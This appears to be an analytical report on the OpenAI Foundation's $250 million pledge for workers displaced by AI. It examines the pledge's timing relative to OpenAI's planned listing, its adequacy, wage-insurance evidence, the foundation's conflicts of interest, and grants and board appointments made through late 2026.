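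Meanwhile, politicians were discussing who should own AI companies. In the first week of June, Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI, the Associated Press reported. President Trump had also spoken in favour of giving the public a share in AI's growth. A plan like Sanders's could cost OpenAI's shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, so potential investors probably considered it, although press reports from those weeks did not quote any investors on the subject.

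On 8 June, at about the same time as OpenAI announced its filing, Altman published a statement on the company's goals, in which he wrote that OpenAI was "working to ensure the gains are widely shared". The statement links the promise of shared wealth to the listing more closely than the pledge does, because it came from the company's own chief executive on the day of the announcement.

The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares to win the Trump administration's backing, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026). At the spring valuation, those shares were worth about $43 billion, some 170 times the pledge. The offer makes it more plausible that the pledge also had a political purpose. But if OpenAI thought it needed to offer $43 billion for political support, it can't have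 expected the foundation's $250 million to win much.

The pledge was also cheap publicity for the company, which contributed no money to it. Even if OpenAI had paid the $250 million itself, it would have spent less than four days' revenue.

### Evidence against it

The foundation planned to spend money on jobs before the filing was reported. On 24 March, eight weeks before the Journal's story, Taylor had listed jobs among the foundation's subjects and promised details soon. Anyone who read only Soni and Seetharaman's report could easily have missed this, because their description of the March promise included life sciences and community programmes but not jobs.

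The March promise shows that the foundation did not invent the programme in response to the May reports. The foundation may still have had the listing in mind, since Reuters had reported in 2025 that OpenAI was considering filing as soon as the second half of 2026. Almost anything the foundation announced after the restructuring would have come during preparations for a listing, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the listing motivated the pledge.

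The restructuring had also given the foundation a fortune and a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose, so it would have had to give money away even if OpenAI had stayed private. But the duty set no minimum amount, deadline or subject for its grants, so it does not explain why the foundation announced this programme in May.

The contents of the announcement are stronger evidence against the claim. Siddarth and Zaremba proposed studying higher taxes on capital and a windfall mechanism, and buyers of OpenAI shares would be among those paying. An announcement meant to please investors would more likely have focused on scholarships and retraining and left out the taxes. However, the proposals might appeal to voters and politicians, whose goodwill a company about to list also needs.

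OpenAI could also talk to investors privately under Rule 163B, so it had little need to reach them through a charity's website. The pledge seems more likely to have been aimed at the general public and state officials. Three weeks before the pledge, the Eyes on OpenAI coalition had asked California's attorney general to reopen the agreement with OpenAI, and a visible programme for workers could help the foundation respond to that request. If reputation influenced the timing, the attorney general may have mattered as much as the planned listing.

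The foundation would probably have announced something about jobs in 2026 even without a listing. The listing may have affected the pledge's date, its size or how widely OpenAI publicised it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Records that could settle the question

The foundation's board papers would be the best evidence of whether the listing influenced the pledge's timing. If the board had chosen the date and budget in April, after Siddarth and Zaremba presented a plan, the listing would look much less important. If the company's communications staff or bankers had asked the foundation to bring the announcement forward, the critics would have a strong case. Messages between the foundation and the company's lawyers could also be useful, because careful lawyers would have wanted to check the text for gun-jumping.

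The public registration statement will be easier to obtain once OpenAI files it. Its list of risks will almost certainly include public hostility to AI and new taxes or regulation, but that alone would mean little, because lawyers include nearly every risk they can think of. It would be more revealing if OpenAI cited the foundation's pledge as a reason to worry less about those risks, or if executives used the pledge in their presentations to investors before the listing. Either would show that the company found the pledge useful for selling shares, but not that the foundation had made it for that purpose.

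The SEC also publishes its staff's comments on the drafts, and the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Any staff questions about the foundation's public statements would appear in those letters. The public will see all of these documents later than observers expected in May, because OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027.

### The foundation's interest in a successful listing

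The foundation would gain from a successful listing whatever its reasons for the pledge. Friar told the Associated Press that the public markets were "much bigger than the private markets", which helps large shareholders sell as well as companies raise money. Discussing Anthropic's fund, Ritter said that a listed company's donations could come from selling shares or perhaps later from cash dividends. OpenAI was losing money and unlikely to pay dividends soon, so the foundation would have to rely on selling shares.

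The foundation could make much larger grants by selling even a small part of its stake. At the spring value of about $190 billion, selling 1% of the stake each year would bring in $1.9 billion, more than seven times the pledge. If the shares listed 10% above or below that value, the stake would gain or lose $19 billion on paper.

The foundation's charitable and financial motives are hard to separate. The pledge would pay for itself if it raised OpenAI's share price by 0.13%, an effect too small to detect among ordinary price movements. A director who cared only about charity could therefore want good publicity before the listing, because a higher share price would leave more money for grants.

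The same interest could discourage the foundation from doing its job. If its safety committee blocked a dangerous model a month before the listing and the share price fell by 10%, the foundation would lose $19 billion on paper, or 76 times what it had pledged to workers.

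## The objection that OpenAI is paying for disruption it causes

OpenAI sells software that may replace workers, and the foundation that controls the company has offered to help those workers with wealth from the same business. Critics have raised several objections, two of which are convincing. The money is far too little to compensate displaced workers, and a foundation that owns more than a fifth of OpenAI is badly placed to choose who studies the company's effect on jobs.

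### Reactions to the pledge itself

Few people made these arguments specifically about the pledge. Besides Metaverse Post, which doubted the foundation's independence, the main examples are the satirical site SiliconSnark and an unsigned article, *Why OpenAI’s $250 Million AI Disruption Fund Is Too Small to Matter*. Union leaders, politicians and columnists often discussed what AI companies owe the public that summer, but they mostly focused on laws, taxes and ownership. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, would probably have been the first person a reporter called for a reaction. Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, and Semafor both interviewed her in early June, but neither recorded any comment on the pledge.

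The fullest response came from SiliconSnark on 28 May, the day after the announcement. It called the money the "Oops, We Automated Your Job" fund and joked that "the fire extinguisher has cap table exposure." (A cap table lists who owns a company's shares.) Despite the jokes, it was fairly favourable. It thought measurement was the best part of the plan, because the same AI tool might help a rural clinic, shrink a call centre and let a few founders start companies, and no single national statistic would explain all of that. It also credited the foundation with admitting that retraining would not be enough. It concluded that people should take the pledge seriously, but not as "absolution".

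### How far $250 million goes

The unsigned article divided $250 million by roughly 160 million American workers and got less than $2 each. The arithmetic is right, but most of those workers will not lose their jobs to AI this year, so it is more useful to divide the money among those who do. Employers attributed about 88,000 job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, so 100,000 is a cautious estimate for the full year and would mean $2,500 for each displaced worker.

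The US government has already run a version of the wage-loss insurance that Siddarth and Zaremba mentioned, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2015), it paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development gives the example of someone whose pay falls from $40,000 to $30,000 a year and who receives $5,000 a year. At that rate, $2,500 would last six months.

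Even $10,000 covers only a small part of what many people lose. Economists have estimated that Americans who lose a long-held job typically earn 15 to 25% less for the rest of their careers, a total loss of about $220,000. For 100,000 such workers, the loss would be $22 billion, 88 times the pledge. Many people whom AI displaces will be younger and lose less, but the foundation could not come close to compensating them either.

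| Compared with | Amount | The pledge as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's stake, October 2025 | $130 billion | 0.19% |
| Its shares and rights to shares, end of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.15% |
| A 5% payout on the October stake | $6.5 billion a year | 3.8% |
| Federal spending on TAA, fiscal 2016 | $861 million a year | 29% |

The whole $250 million pledge would have paid for about three and a half months of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which was only one of several federal programmes for people out of work.

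Private foundations can count all their grants towards the 5% minimum payout, so comparing a single programme with it is a little unfair. The $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation promised in March for all its work over the next year is a better comparison, but it is still only 15% of the $6.5 billion minimum. At the higher valuation of spring 2026, it is closer to 11%.

A new grant maker has some reason to start slowly, especially with research grants, because someone has to review the proposals. Coefficient Giving, which has made grants for more than a decade, says it first directed more than $1 billion in a single year in 2025. There is less reason to delay direct help to workers, because a state unemployment office could distribute $250 million quickly if the foundation paid for an existing benefit.

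The foundation can also reply that the sum is only "initial". SiliconSnark called it "a useful down payment on a much larger invoice", which is slightly generous, because a down payment normally comes with an agreement to pay the rest. The foundation's community fund is mildly encouraging, since Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported plans for another $50 million after the first $50 million.

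The pledge is too small to compensate workers for the disruption, but it is large for a research budget. Altman gave a reported $14 million of his own money to a basic-income study, according to Inside Philanthropy, and the pledge is nearly 18 times that amount.

### Testing policies on a small scale

Siddarth and Zaremba wanted to pay for pilots, and wage insurance is a good example of what people can learn from a test. Economists had been proposing it in the United States since the 1980s, but nobody had measured its causal effect there until *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which studied 76,500 people who had worked at about 1,000 firms.

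Hyman and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups are much alike, but only the older one could get TAA's wage insurance, so if employment jumps at exactly 50, the wage insurance is a likely cause. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they measured the change in employment at that age among workers whose TAA applications the government had refused, and subtracted it.

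Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, which is about a quarter of the $68,630 average for workers just under the age limit. The gain came mostly from returning to work about three months sooner.

That is also why the scheme cost the government nothing on balance. If a worker drawing $400 a week in unemployment benefits finds a job 13 weeks earlier because of the insurance, the government saves $5,200, slightly more than a year's payment in Wisconsin's example. It also collects tax on the new wages.

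It is hard to know whether the same scheme would work for people who lose their jobs to AI. The study is most informative about workers near 50. Under Wisconsin's rules, anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 was ineligible, so a programmer who fell from $150,000 to $90,000 would get nothing. Eligible workers were also no more likely than others to move to a different industry, which could be a serious weakness if AI shrinks a whole occupation. The details of the rules also matter. A Canadian trial offered a more generous subsidy, but participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, few received it, and the effects were modest.

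The foundation could afford a trial to answer some of these questions. It could recruit 4,000 laid-off office workers under 50 and offer wage insurance to half of them, chosen by lottery. If all 2,000 received the full $10,000, the payments would total $20 million, or 8% of the pledge. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce an employment gap of more than about three percentage points, so the trial could easily detect an effect as large as the one at age 50.

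Governments do not always keep policies that work, however. TAA stopped accepting new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, when its legal authority expired, according to the US Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report*. By April 2024 the department had received petitions it could not process, covering about 103,500 workers. The programme had served programmers, accountants and call centre staff as well as factory workers, so it reached some of the occupations that AI now threatens.

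Hyman and colleagues published their results nearly two years after the cut-off, so Congress did not have them in time. Still, a policy that pays for itself does not need a charity's money, and a charity would be a poor permanent funder. If the foundation paid for wage insurance, the savings would go to the government. The case for pilots is therefore good where nobody knows what works, but weaker where the main obstacle is that legislators have not acted.

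Working with a government from the beginning may help. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, plans to test training programmes and incentives with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, for the Associated Press, that it started with more than $500 million, twice the pledge, and that the OpenAI Foundation was among its partners. State officials who helped design a pilot have more reason to continue it than members of Congress who read about it years later.

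### Gifts in place of taxes

SiliconSnark worried that philanthropy could become a substitute for government "if everyone gets too comfortable" with private institutions testing public policy. Voters can replace legislators who decide which workers get help, for how long and at whose expense, but displaced workers have no vote over the foundation's board, which can start or end a programme as it likes.

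Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory alternative on 18 June 2026. His bill would give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest American AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. At the spring valuation, that stake in OpenAI was worth $426 billion, about 1,700 times the pledge.

Altman told Sanders earlier that month that he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%, according to people who described their meeting to Cappelletti and Kim (2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). They disagreed about power as well as money, because Sanders wanted the public to own half so that it could take part in the companies' decisions. OpenAI's reported offer of 5% to the government would not have given the public control.

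Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call it unfair when the public takes a share of their companies. This is a good reply to those executives, but it has less force against Altman, who had played down that risk in May. Large job losses also would not by themselves show that public ownership is the best remedy. A tax on profits could raise money for displaced workers without putting the government in charge of an AI company.

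There is little sign that the pledge weakened support for these ideas. Sanders introduced his bill three weeks later, and $250 million is too small to replace a tax that might raise billions. The more realistic danger is that such pledges delay a tax. If a foundation announces a five-year trial, a legislator who dislikes the tax can argue for waiting until the results are in.

The foundation's best reply is that it plans to study taxes on capital and excess profits, which OpenAI might have to pay. Someone needs to do this work. Patrick Schena, writing about Sanders's plan, noted that a public AI fund would require many hard choices (Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). For instance, a law would have to specify which companies count as AI companies and whether the fund could sell or vote its shares. A think tank that worked out those rules now would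 save a future Congress time.

Studying a tax does not mean supporting it, though, and timing matters a good deal to the companies that would pay. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and capital accounts now, and new kinds of taxes only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Siddarth and Zaremba also reserved new taxes mainly for the more extreme scenarios. This sequence may be sound policy, since nobody knows how much damage AI will do, but it is also the one an AI company would prefer. The fear that gifts will replace taxes is reasonable, but so far it is a prediction.

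### A budget that rises with OpenAI's share price

The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, which may come partly from employers who buy its products to replace staff. Taylor presented this link as an advantage, while critics see it as the main problem with the arrangement.

The source of the money is not a strong objection by itself. When a factory pollutes a river, people usually want the factory to pay for the cleanup. The foundation's shares in OpenAI could even work as a kind of insurance, because if AI replaces a great many workers and OpenAI earns much of the profit, the shares will be worth most when workers need help most.

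That insurance fails if the profits go elsewhere. Suppose cheap models from several competitors replace half of all call centre workers, and competition keeps prices so low that OpenAI earns little. The savings would go to the companies that employed those workers, or to those companies' customers. The foundation's stake would then lose value just as the need for its money grew. Selling some of the shares now and investing in other industries would be safer. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition had suggested this before the pledge, though its concern was the risk of an AI crash.

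The stake also gives the foundation a reason to protect OpenAI. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity made this point in March, before the pledge, in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026): "They're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company." Nobody can test that prediction yet.

Public ownership would not remove this incentive. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argued that if the public owned AI companies, the government would have a reason to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it works badly. A government with $426 billion of OpenAI stock would find it hard to pass a law that halved the company's value. The objection that the foundation's budget depends on OpenAI therefore applies to Sanders's fund too. An ordinary tax on many companies would create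 a weaker incentive, because the government would depend less on any one of them.

### Who chooses the research

The foundation's dependence on OpenAI does the most damage when it funds research, because a study that finds little harm from ChatGPT is less convincing if the funder owns $190 billion of the company that makes it. Retraining is less affected, since a retrained nurse is just as qualified if OpenAI stock paid for the course.

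A funder can influence a field without changing any results. If it pays for ten studies of how AI helps small businesses and one of how AI affects wages, all eleven can be done honestly and the overall picture will still be too positive. SiliconSnark asked what would happen when the companies that fund the research disliked its conclusions. They may fund other questions next time.

OpenAI's record gives some cause for concern. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025 after complaining that its economic research team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources said that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s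 Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the team's scope. Nobody has accused the foundation of suppressing a study, but it shares most of its directors with the company.

The foundation's board has become only slightly more independent since the pledge. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is not on the company's board. Nine of its eleven directors still sat on both boards in October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a start-up and OpenAI business partner that sells AI agents for customer service. If the foundation paid for a study of call centre jobs, his roles at OpenAI and Sierra would both give him reason to hope for a reassuring result.

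The foundation is also hiring its own economists. Its job advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, describes a small team whose leader will select research agendas and build the field "among AGI-serious economic thinkers". This wording may tilt the research toward economists who expect AI to transform the economy. They are more likely to take mass displacement seriously, so the lab might well publish alarming findings. An economist who thinks AI's effects will be ordinary and slow might struggle to get a grant. Investors in OpenAI would also prefer to hear that AI will transform the economy.

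Siddarth and Zaremba said they wanted to strengthen an "independent, well-resourced" group of organisations working on these questions. Money could help, because AI companies are hiring the experts. Jewish World Review reported in July that, since May, Google and Anthropic had recruited three leading economics professors who study AI and jobs. A university with a generous grant might have kept one of them. But if the grant came from the OpenAI Foundation, the professor would still depend indirectly on money from an AI company.

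The company can also help by giving researchers access to data. In June OpenAI invited outside economists to propose studies using data about how people use its tools. Matias and Epps had complained in 2025 that the company offered nothing like this to mental health researchers. The economists will learn things they could not learn from payroll records, but OpenAI chooses among the proposals.

A rich foundation can pay for trustworthy research on the industry that made it rich. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which owes its fortune to steel, helped pay for the wage insurance study, along with the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Andrew Carnegie sold his steel company before he set up the Carnegie Corporation, and its grants today do not depend on the price of steel. The OpenAI Foundation could get closer to that independence without selling any shares. It could give,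 say, $100 million to a research council with its own board, let the council choose the projects, and require every team to publish its results. Until it does something similar, this objection stands, even if every researcher it funds is honest.

### What compensation leaves out

Some critics think paying displaced workers does not address the main problem. Shuler told Brady she could not name one industrial transition that had gone well. When companies moved production abroad, she said, the country had no plan and "did not include workers' voices". She wanted workers to help develop the technology they would have to use, and mentioned the AFL-CIO's 2023 agreement with Microsoft. Shuler was also sceptical of giving the public shares in AI companies. She agreed with Semafor's interviewer that how these companies earn their returns matters more than the returns themselves.

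More than 40 organisations had made a similar case in a letter to Congress in the spring, warning that employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination and endanger their rights (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). These harms affect people who still have jobs. If a faulty program marks a warehouse worker as slow, the worker needs a right to challenge the decision, and wage insurance would not help.

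The moral principle behind this objection is sound. A company that poisons a village's water cannot make it right by offering to pay the hospital bills. But losing a job to new technology is not always the same kind of wrong. If a new supermarket drives a corner shop out of business, most people feel sorry for the shopkeeper but don't think the supermarket did anything wrong. Automation has elements of both cases. Employers decide whether to dismiss anyone, and their customers may benefit from lower prices. But OpenAI makes money from those decisions, and its chief executive had predicted that whole categories of work would disappear.

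Siddarth and Zaremba did not claim that the pledge justified any of this, so the principle does not refute anything they wrote. It would matter if OpenAI used the pledge to argue against regulation. Mike Scutari made a similar complaint in Inside Philanthropy, writing that Altman's own giving was mostly about "addressing the messes that AI will cause." Cleaning up a mess is still better than leaving it, and a critic can welcome the money while asking OpenAI to cause less damage.

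The foundation can respond to that request better than any other charity because it appoints OpenAI's directors. It could press the company to publish which kinds of jobs its business customers are automating, or to consult unions before releasing a product meant to replace a particular occupation. The directors might resist for the sake of shareholders. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that they wanted workers to have more say over how AI is used, but they proposed doing this through grants and partnerships and did not mention the foundation's power over OpenAI.

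## The grants and the delayed listing, June to December 2026

By early December 2026, six months after the pledge, there was no public sign of a first initiative from the OpenAI Foundation's Economic Futures program. The foundation had not published how much of the $250 million it had committed or paid either. It had promised the first initiatives "later this year", so it still had a few weeks left. OpenAI had meanwhile put off its stock market listing until 2027.

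In early November, the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page covered subjects including city services, community grants, health data, forecasts for small farmers and new directors. None was about an Economic Futures initiative, and no report of one seems to have appeared in the following weeks.

The foundation met its overall grant goal early, approving about $1 billion in the eight months to early December, well within the year it had allowed itself in March. In August, when the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it was "well on our way" to that goal, it named AI resilience, life sciences and civil society among the areas for the money. The March list had also included jobs and economic impact. The change probably reflects a reorganisation, because the foundation now places its economic work inside the AI Resilience programme. Still, none of the examples it gave in August of work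 under way concerned displaced workers. They covered Alzheimer's disease, biological threats, medical advances and civil society.

A staff shortage may explain part of the delay. In August the foundation was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations to build the systems for giving money away on a large scale. But the health programme had announced $100 million of grants in April, when the foundation was smaller.

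Several other announcements between June and November could easily pass for spending from the pledge.

| Announcement | Amount | Who pays | Part of the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econ Lab (job advertisement) | No budget given | The foundation | Yes |
| RAISE US, June | More than $500 million from all backers | The foundation, companies and other charities | Possibly |
| Cities Deliver, October | $50 million | The foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation | Probably not |
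| People-First AI Fund, second round, October | $50 million | The foundation | No |
| Policy projects, September | Not given | The company | No |
| King's Trust, November | £1 million | The company | No |

### RAISE US

RAISE US, the nonprofit that Raimondo and Holcomb launched on 25 June, is the strongest candidate. Constantin (2026) reported in *RAISE US* that the nonprofit started with more than $500 million and was aiming for $1 billion in commitments spread over several years. PYMNTS reported that most of the budget would go to pilot programmes, which a staff of about 15 would oversee.

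The foundation's role in RAISE US fits the terms of the pledge. Siddarth and Zaremba had written that the $250 million would pay for "institutional partnerships" and help start new projects, and RAISE US, which appeared only four weeks after the pledge, was both. However, press reports on the launch gave no figure for the foundation's contribution and did not connect it with the pledge.

An equal split of the $500 million among RAISE US's more than two dozen backers would come to roughly $20 million each, or 8% of the foundation's pledge. The foundation may have promised more because it was one of the main partners. It would probably have paid only part of the money by December, since the commitments run over several years.

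Reporters also disagreed about whether the OpenAI Foundation or the company was paying. Constantin listed OpenAI beside Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as rival companies that were "writing cheques". Chalfant (2026), in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, named the OpenAI Foundation, as did Boak. The foundation is more likely to be the donor, because Chalfant and Boak identified it specifically and Constantin used the name "OpenAI" loosely. If the company had paid, the money could not count towards the foundation's pledge.

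RAISE US planned to focus on education and training, and to connect schools more closely with employers so that laid-off workers would have jobs to move into. Siddarth and Zaremba had been cautious about retraining, but RAISE US was also considering corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people employed. For example, a state could give a tax credit to an insurer that moved its claims clerks to other work instead of dismissing them. A pilot could compare insurers that received the credit with similar ones that did not.

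Even the full $1 billion would provide little direct support. Boak cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs within five years, and $1 billion spread across that many jobs is $40 each. Raimondo's plan depends on governments copying whatever works. She told Boak that she expected little from Congress on this issue soon, but thought it would look at the states' results when it did act.

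Reactions to RAISE US were mostly brief. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) pointed out that competing AI labs were paying to deal with damage "that their own technology could cause", but did not say whether this was good or bad. When the group received more corporate money in October, Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, described the support as a way for companies to get ahead of economic and political disruption. On that reading, the backers had a motive beyond charity, and the foundation would too if its directors were thinking of OpenAI's reputation.

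Boak quoted an outsider, unlike the four news reports on the pledge compared earlier. Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist who has written a book on education and AI, accepted that AI's wealth could create enough demand for workers to offset the losses. But she doubted that schools or labour policies were preparing people for that work, which she thought would depend on curiosity and flexibility as well as trades such as plumbing. If Ming is right, courses that teach one new occupation may be a poor investment, and the pilots should also test broader education.

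Raimondo called RAISE US "an independent effort", and it is more independent than the foundation in one respect: its budget comes from many companies and charities, so a fall in OpenAI's share price would not ruin it. But all of its large technology backers want customers to adopt AI. The advisory board gives some protection, since it includes Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found the gap for young workers. Shuler had complained that workers were left out of earlier industrial transitions. An advisory seat lets her object early to a bad pilot, though advisers usually cannot stop one.

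### City services and the Rockefeller partnership

On 14 October the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation, another backer of RAISE US, opened a $50 million programme called Cities Deliver. It offers $500,000 to $2 million to nonprofits that help city governments use AI in public services (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). If all the money went into grants, it would pay for 25 to 100 projects. The two foundations hope to reach up to 100 million residents, which works out at 50 cents each, so they must expect to fund software that many people can share.

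This arguably counts. Siddarth and Zaremba wanted to help governments run programmes better and use AI in public services, and economic mobility is one of the four subjects of Cities Deliver. A city that used AI to process benefit claims in three days instead of three weeks would be doing what they described.

The other three subjects are public health, environmental resilience and civic engagement. The programme grew out of a meeting on AI and cities that Rockefeller and OpenAI organised in 2023, long before the pledge. Rockefeller's earlier projects included flood alerts in Rio de Janeiro and forecasts of dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia. These have nothing to do with AI's effects on jobs, though they may be very useful. Anna Makanju, who heads the OpenAI Foundation's separate programme for civil society and philanthropy, spoke for the foundation at the launch. The announcement did not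 mention the pledge.

Counting Cities Deliver toward the pledge would not change how much the foundation had paid by early December. Applications closed on 29 November, so recipients were very unlikely to have been chosen by then. If the foundation later counts its contribution, the split between the two charities will matter, because half of the $50 million would be 10% of the pledge.

### The Econ Lab

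The OpenAI Foundation linked only one of these projects to the pledge. In an advertisement for a "Head of Econ Lab", it introduced the job by describing the $250 million commitment. The lab would be part of the "direct work" the pledge was meant to cover.

Its head would run separate projects and decide for each one whether to hire someone, make a grant, offer a fellowship or commission a study. The foundation suggested three kinds of colleague: an economist with practical experience, a specialist in growth or theory, and a leading thinker on "gradual disempowerment". That is the idea that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy and government as AI takes over more of the work, without any single crisis.

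The disempowerment specialist makes the lab unusual. Most research on AI and jobs is about who will lose work and how much they will earn afterwards. A disempowerment specialist would also ask what happens to voters' power if a government no longer depends on taxes from their wages. This is a serious question for the long-term part of the pledge, but studying it would do little for workers who need a job soon.

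The head's salary range was $300,000 to $600,000. Four people at the top of that range would cost $2.4 million a year, or about 1% of the pledge, so unless the lab made large grants, nearly all the money would be left for other purposes. The foundation gave no budget for those grants. It wanted the head to produce summaries that would let its leaders trust the lab's choices without reviewing every proposal. Less review could give the economists more freedom from the board, most of whose members also serve the company, but the head would still report to the foundation and could be fired for backing a study it disliked.

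By early November, the foundation had not announced on its news page that it had filled the post. If the lab still had no head, it could not have done much of the promised direct work by then.

### Community grants and the company's own programmes

The foundation's second round of community grants was separate from its $250 million worker pledge. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The average grant was about $307,000, more than 50% higher than in the first round.

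These grants had even less to do with jobs than the 2025 round, which had at least offered money for "economic opportunity". The three priorities this time were community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Recipients included a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, that is testing AI to help with new cases and multilingual material, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. The legal aid office might well help someone who has lost a job, but that was not the fund's purpose.

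The pledge left open whether grantees would have to use OpenAI's products. In the second round, the foundation let the nonprofits choose any AI product, or none, and put no restrictions on how they spent the money. If it followed the same rule in the Economic Futures program, a charity that built an advice tool for unemployed people could use a competitor's model. That would reduce the suspicion that the foundation was buying customers for OpenAI.

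OpenAI itself ran other programmes on AI and the economy. Through its Economic Research Exchange, it invited outside economists to propose studies using its data. It also paid for policy projects at think tanks and universities. *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes one recipient, a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that is building a system to predict how people would respond to a policy, such as a cash handout, before a government introduces it. The system uses anonymised profiles based on the spending of 1.5 million South Koreans.

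This project is close to the economic simulations that most interested Siddarth and Zaremba. The real spending records help with a weakness of such simulations, because the team can check whether its artificial consumers behave like the people they represent. This check works for a cash handout today, but much less well for an economy in which few people have jobs. The company paid for the project, so it cannot count towards the pledge, though the foundation might gladly have funded it.

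In November the company also announced £1 million for the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to as many as 25,000 young people over 18 months, with priority for those not in work or education. That is £40 per person if the charity reaches its target, enough for a short course at most. But the program reaches the age group for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the clearest losses.

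The foundation's tax returns should eventually show more of where its money went, because American charities list their larger domestic grants in them each year. Its 2025 return became public only around the start of December 2026, so its 2026 payments to RAISE US may not appear until late 2027. That return will show the recipients and amounts, but the foundation does not have to identify which payments were part of the $250 million.

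### The offer of a 5% stake

УНН wrote in early July that the talks over OpenAI's reported offer of 5% of its shares to the US government covered setting up a fund to distribute the proceeds. Five weeks earlier, the foundation had offered to pay for research into public wealth funds, apparently while the company was already negotiating over one.

The stake was worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for every American, but the government would have to sell shares to hand that out. If a public fund sold 4% of its holding each year, it would raise about $1.7 billion, enough to give everyone in the country $5. If the fund instead paid only workers who had lost their jobs to AI, and there were 100,000 of them, each would get $17,000. The size of each payment therefore depends as much on who qualifies as on the size of the stake.

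Unlike the pledge, a stake would grow in value if OpenAI did. Elected officials would decide how to use the money instead of a charity's directors, which partly answers the complaint that gifts replace public decisions. But the reported purpose was to gain the administration's support, and a future government could spend the money on something else.

Part of the gift's value would have come from the foundation's stake. If OpenAI had issued enough free shares to give the government 5%, the foundation's stake would have fallen from about 22.3% to 21.2% and lost about $9.5 billion in value, 38 times the pledge. The spring funding round had not reduced the value of the stake, because investors paid for their new shares.

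Some people at the foundation might think this is a good use of charitable wealth, since the money would still go to the public. But it would be a much bigger decision than any grant the board had announced for workers. California's attorney general, who supervises the foundation's assets, would have had reason to ask whether directors who also served the company had approved it for the charity's benefit or for OpenAI's. The news reports described only an offer.

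### New directors

The foundation gained three directors in 2026 after the pledge. On 21 July it announced two of them: David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial services company BNY. Both also joined the company's board. If nobody else joined or left at that time, the share of the foundation's directors who also sat on the company's board rose from seven out of eight to nine out of ten.

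Quartz (2026) connected these appointments with the possible listing, which seems reasonable. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Vince had spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, and Vélez had worked there and at Morgan Stanley. Both firms were among the banks helping OpenAI with its draft prospectus. The foundation emphasised both men's work for charities in health, education and the arts, and their experience of running large institutions should help a foundation with this much money. But their careers suit a company preparing to sell shares better than a new programme for displaced workers.

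Paul Christiano's appointment in September reduced the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later advised the US government on AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he became a full director of only the foundation and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He was the second person, after Zico Kolter, to be a director of only the foundation, which left nine of its eleven directors on both boards.

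The attorneys general had given OpenAI until late October to appoint such a person, and it did so about seven weeks early. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors still served on the company's board as well, only a slightly smaller share than the seven of eight before July. The two directors who serve only the foundation cannot outvote the other nine, including on grants for research that might embarrass OpenAI.

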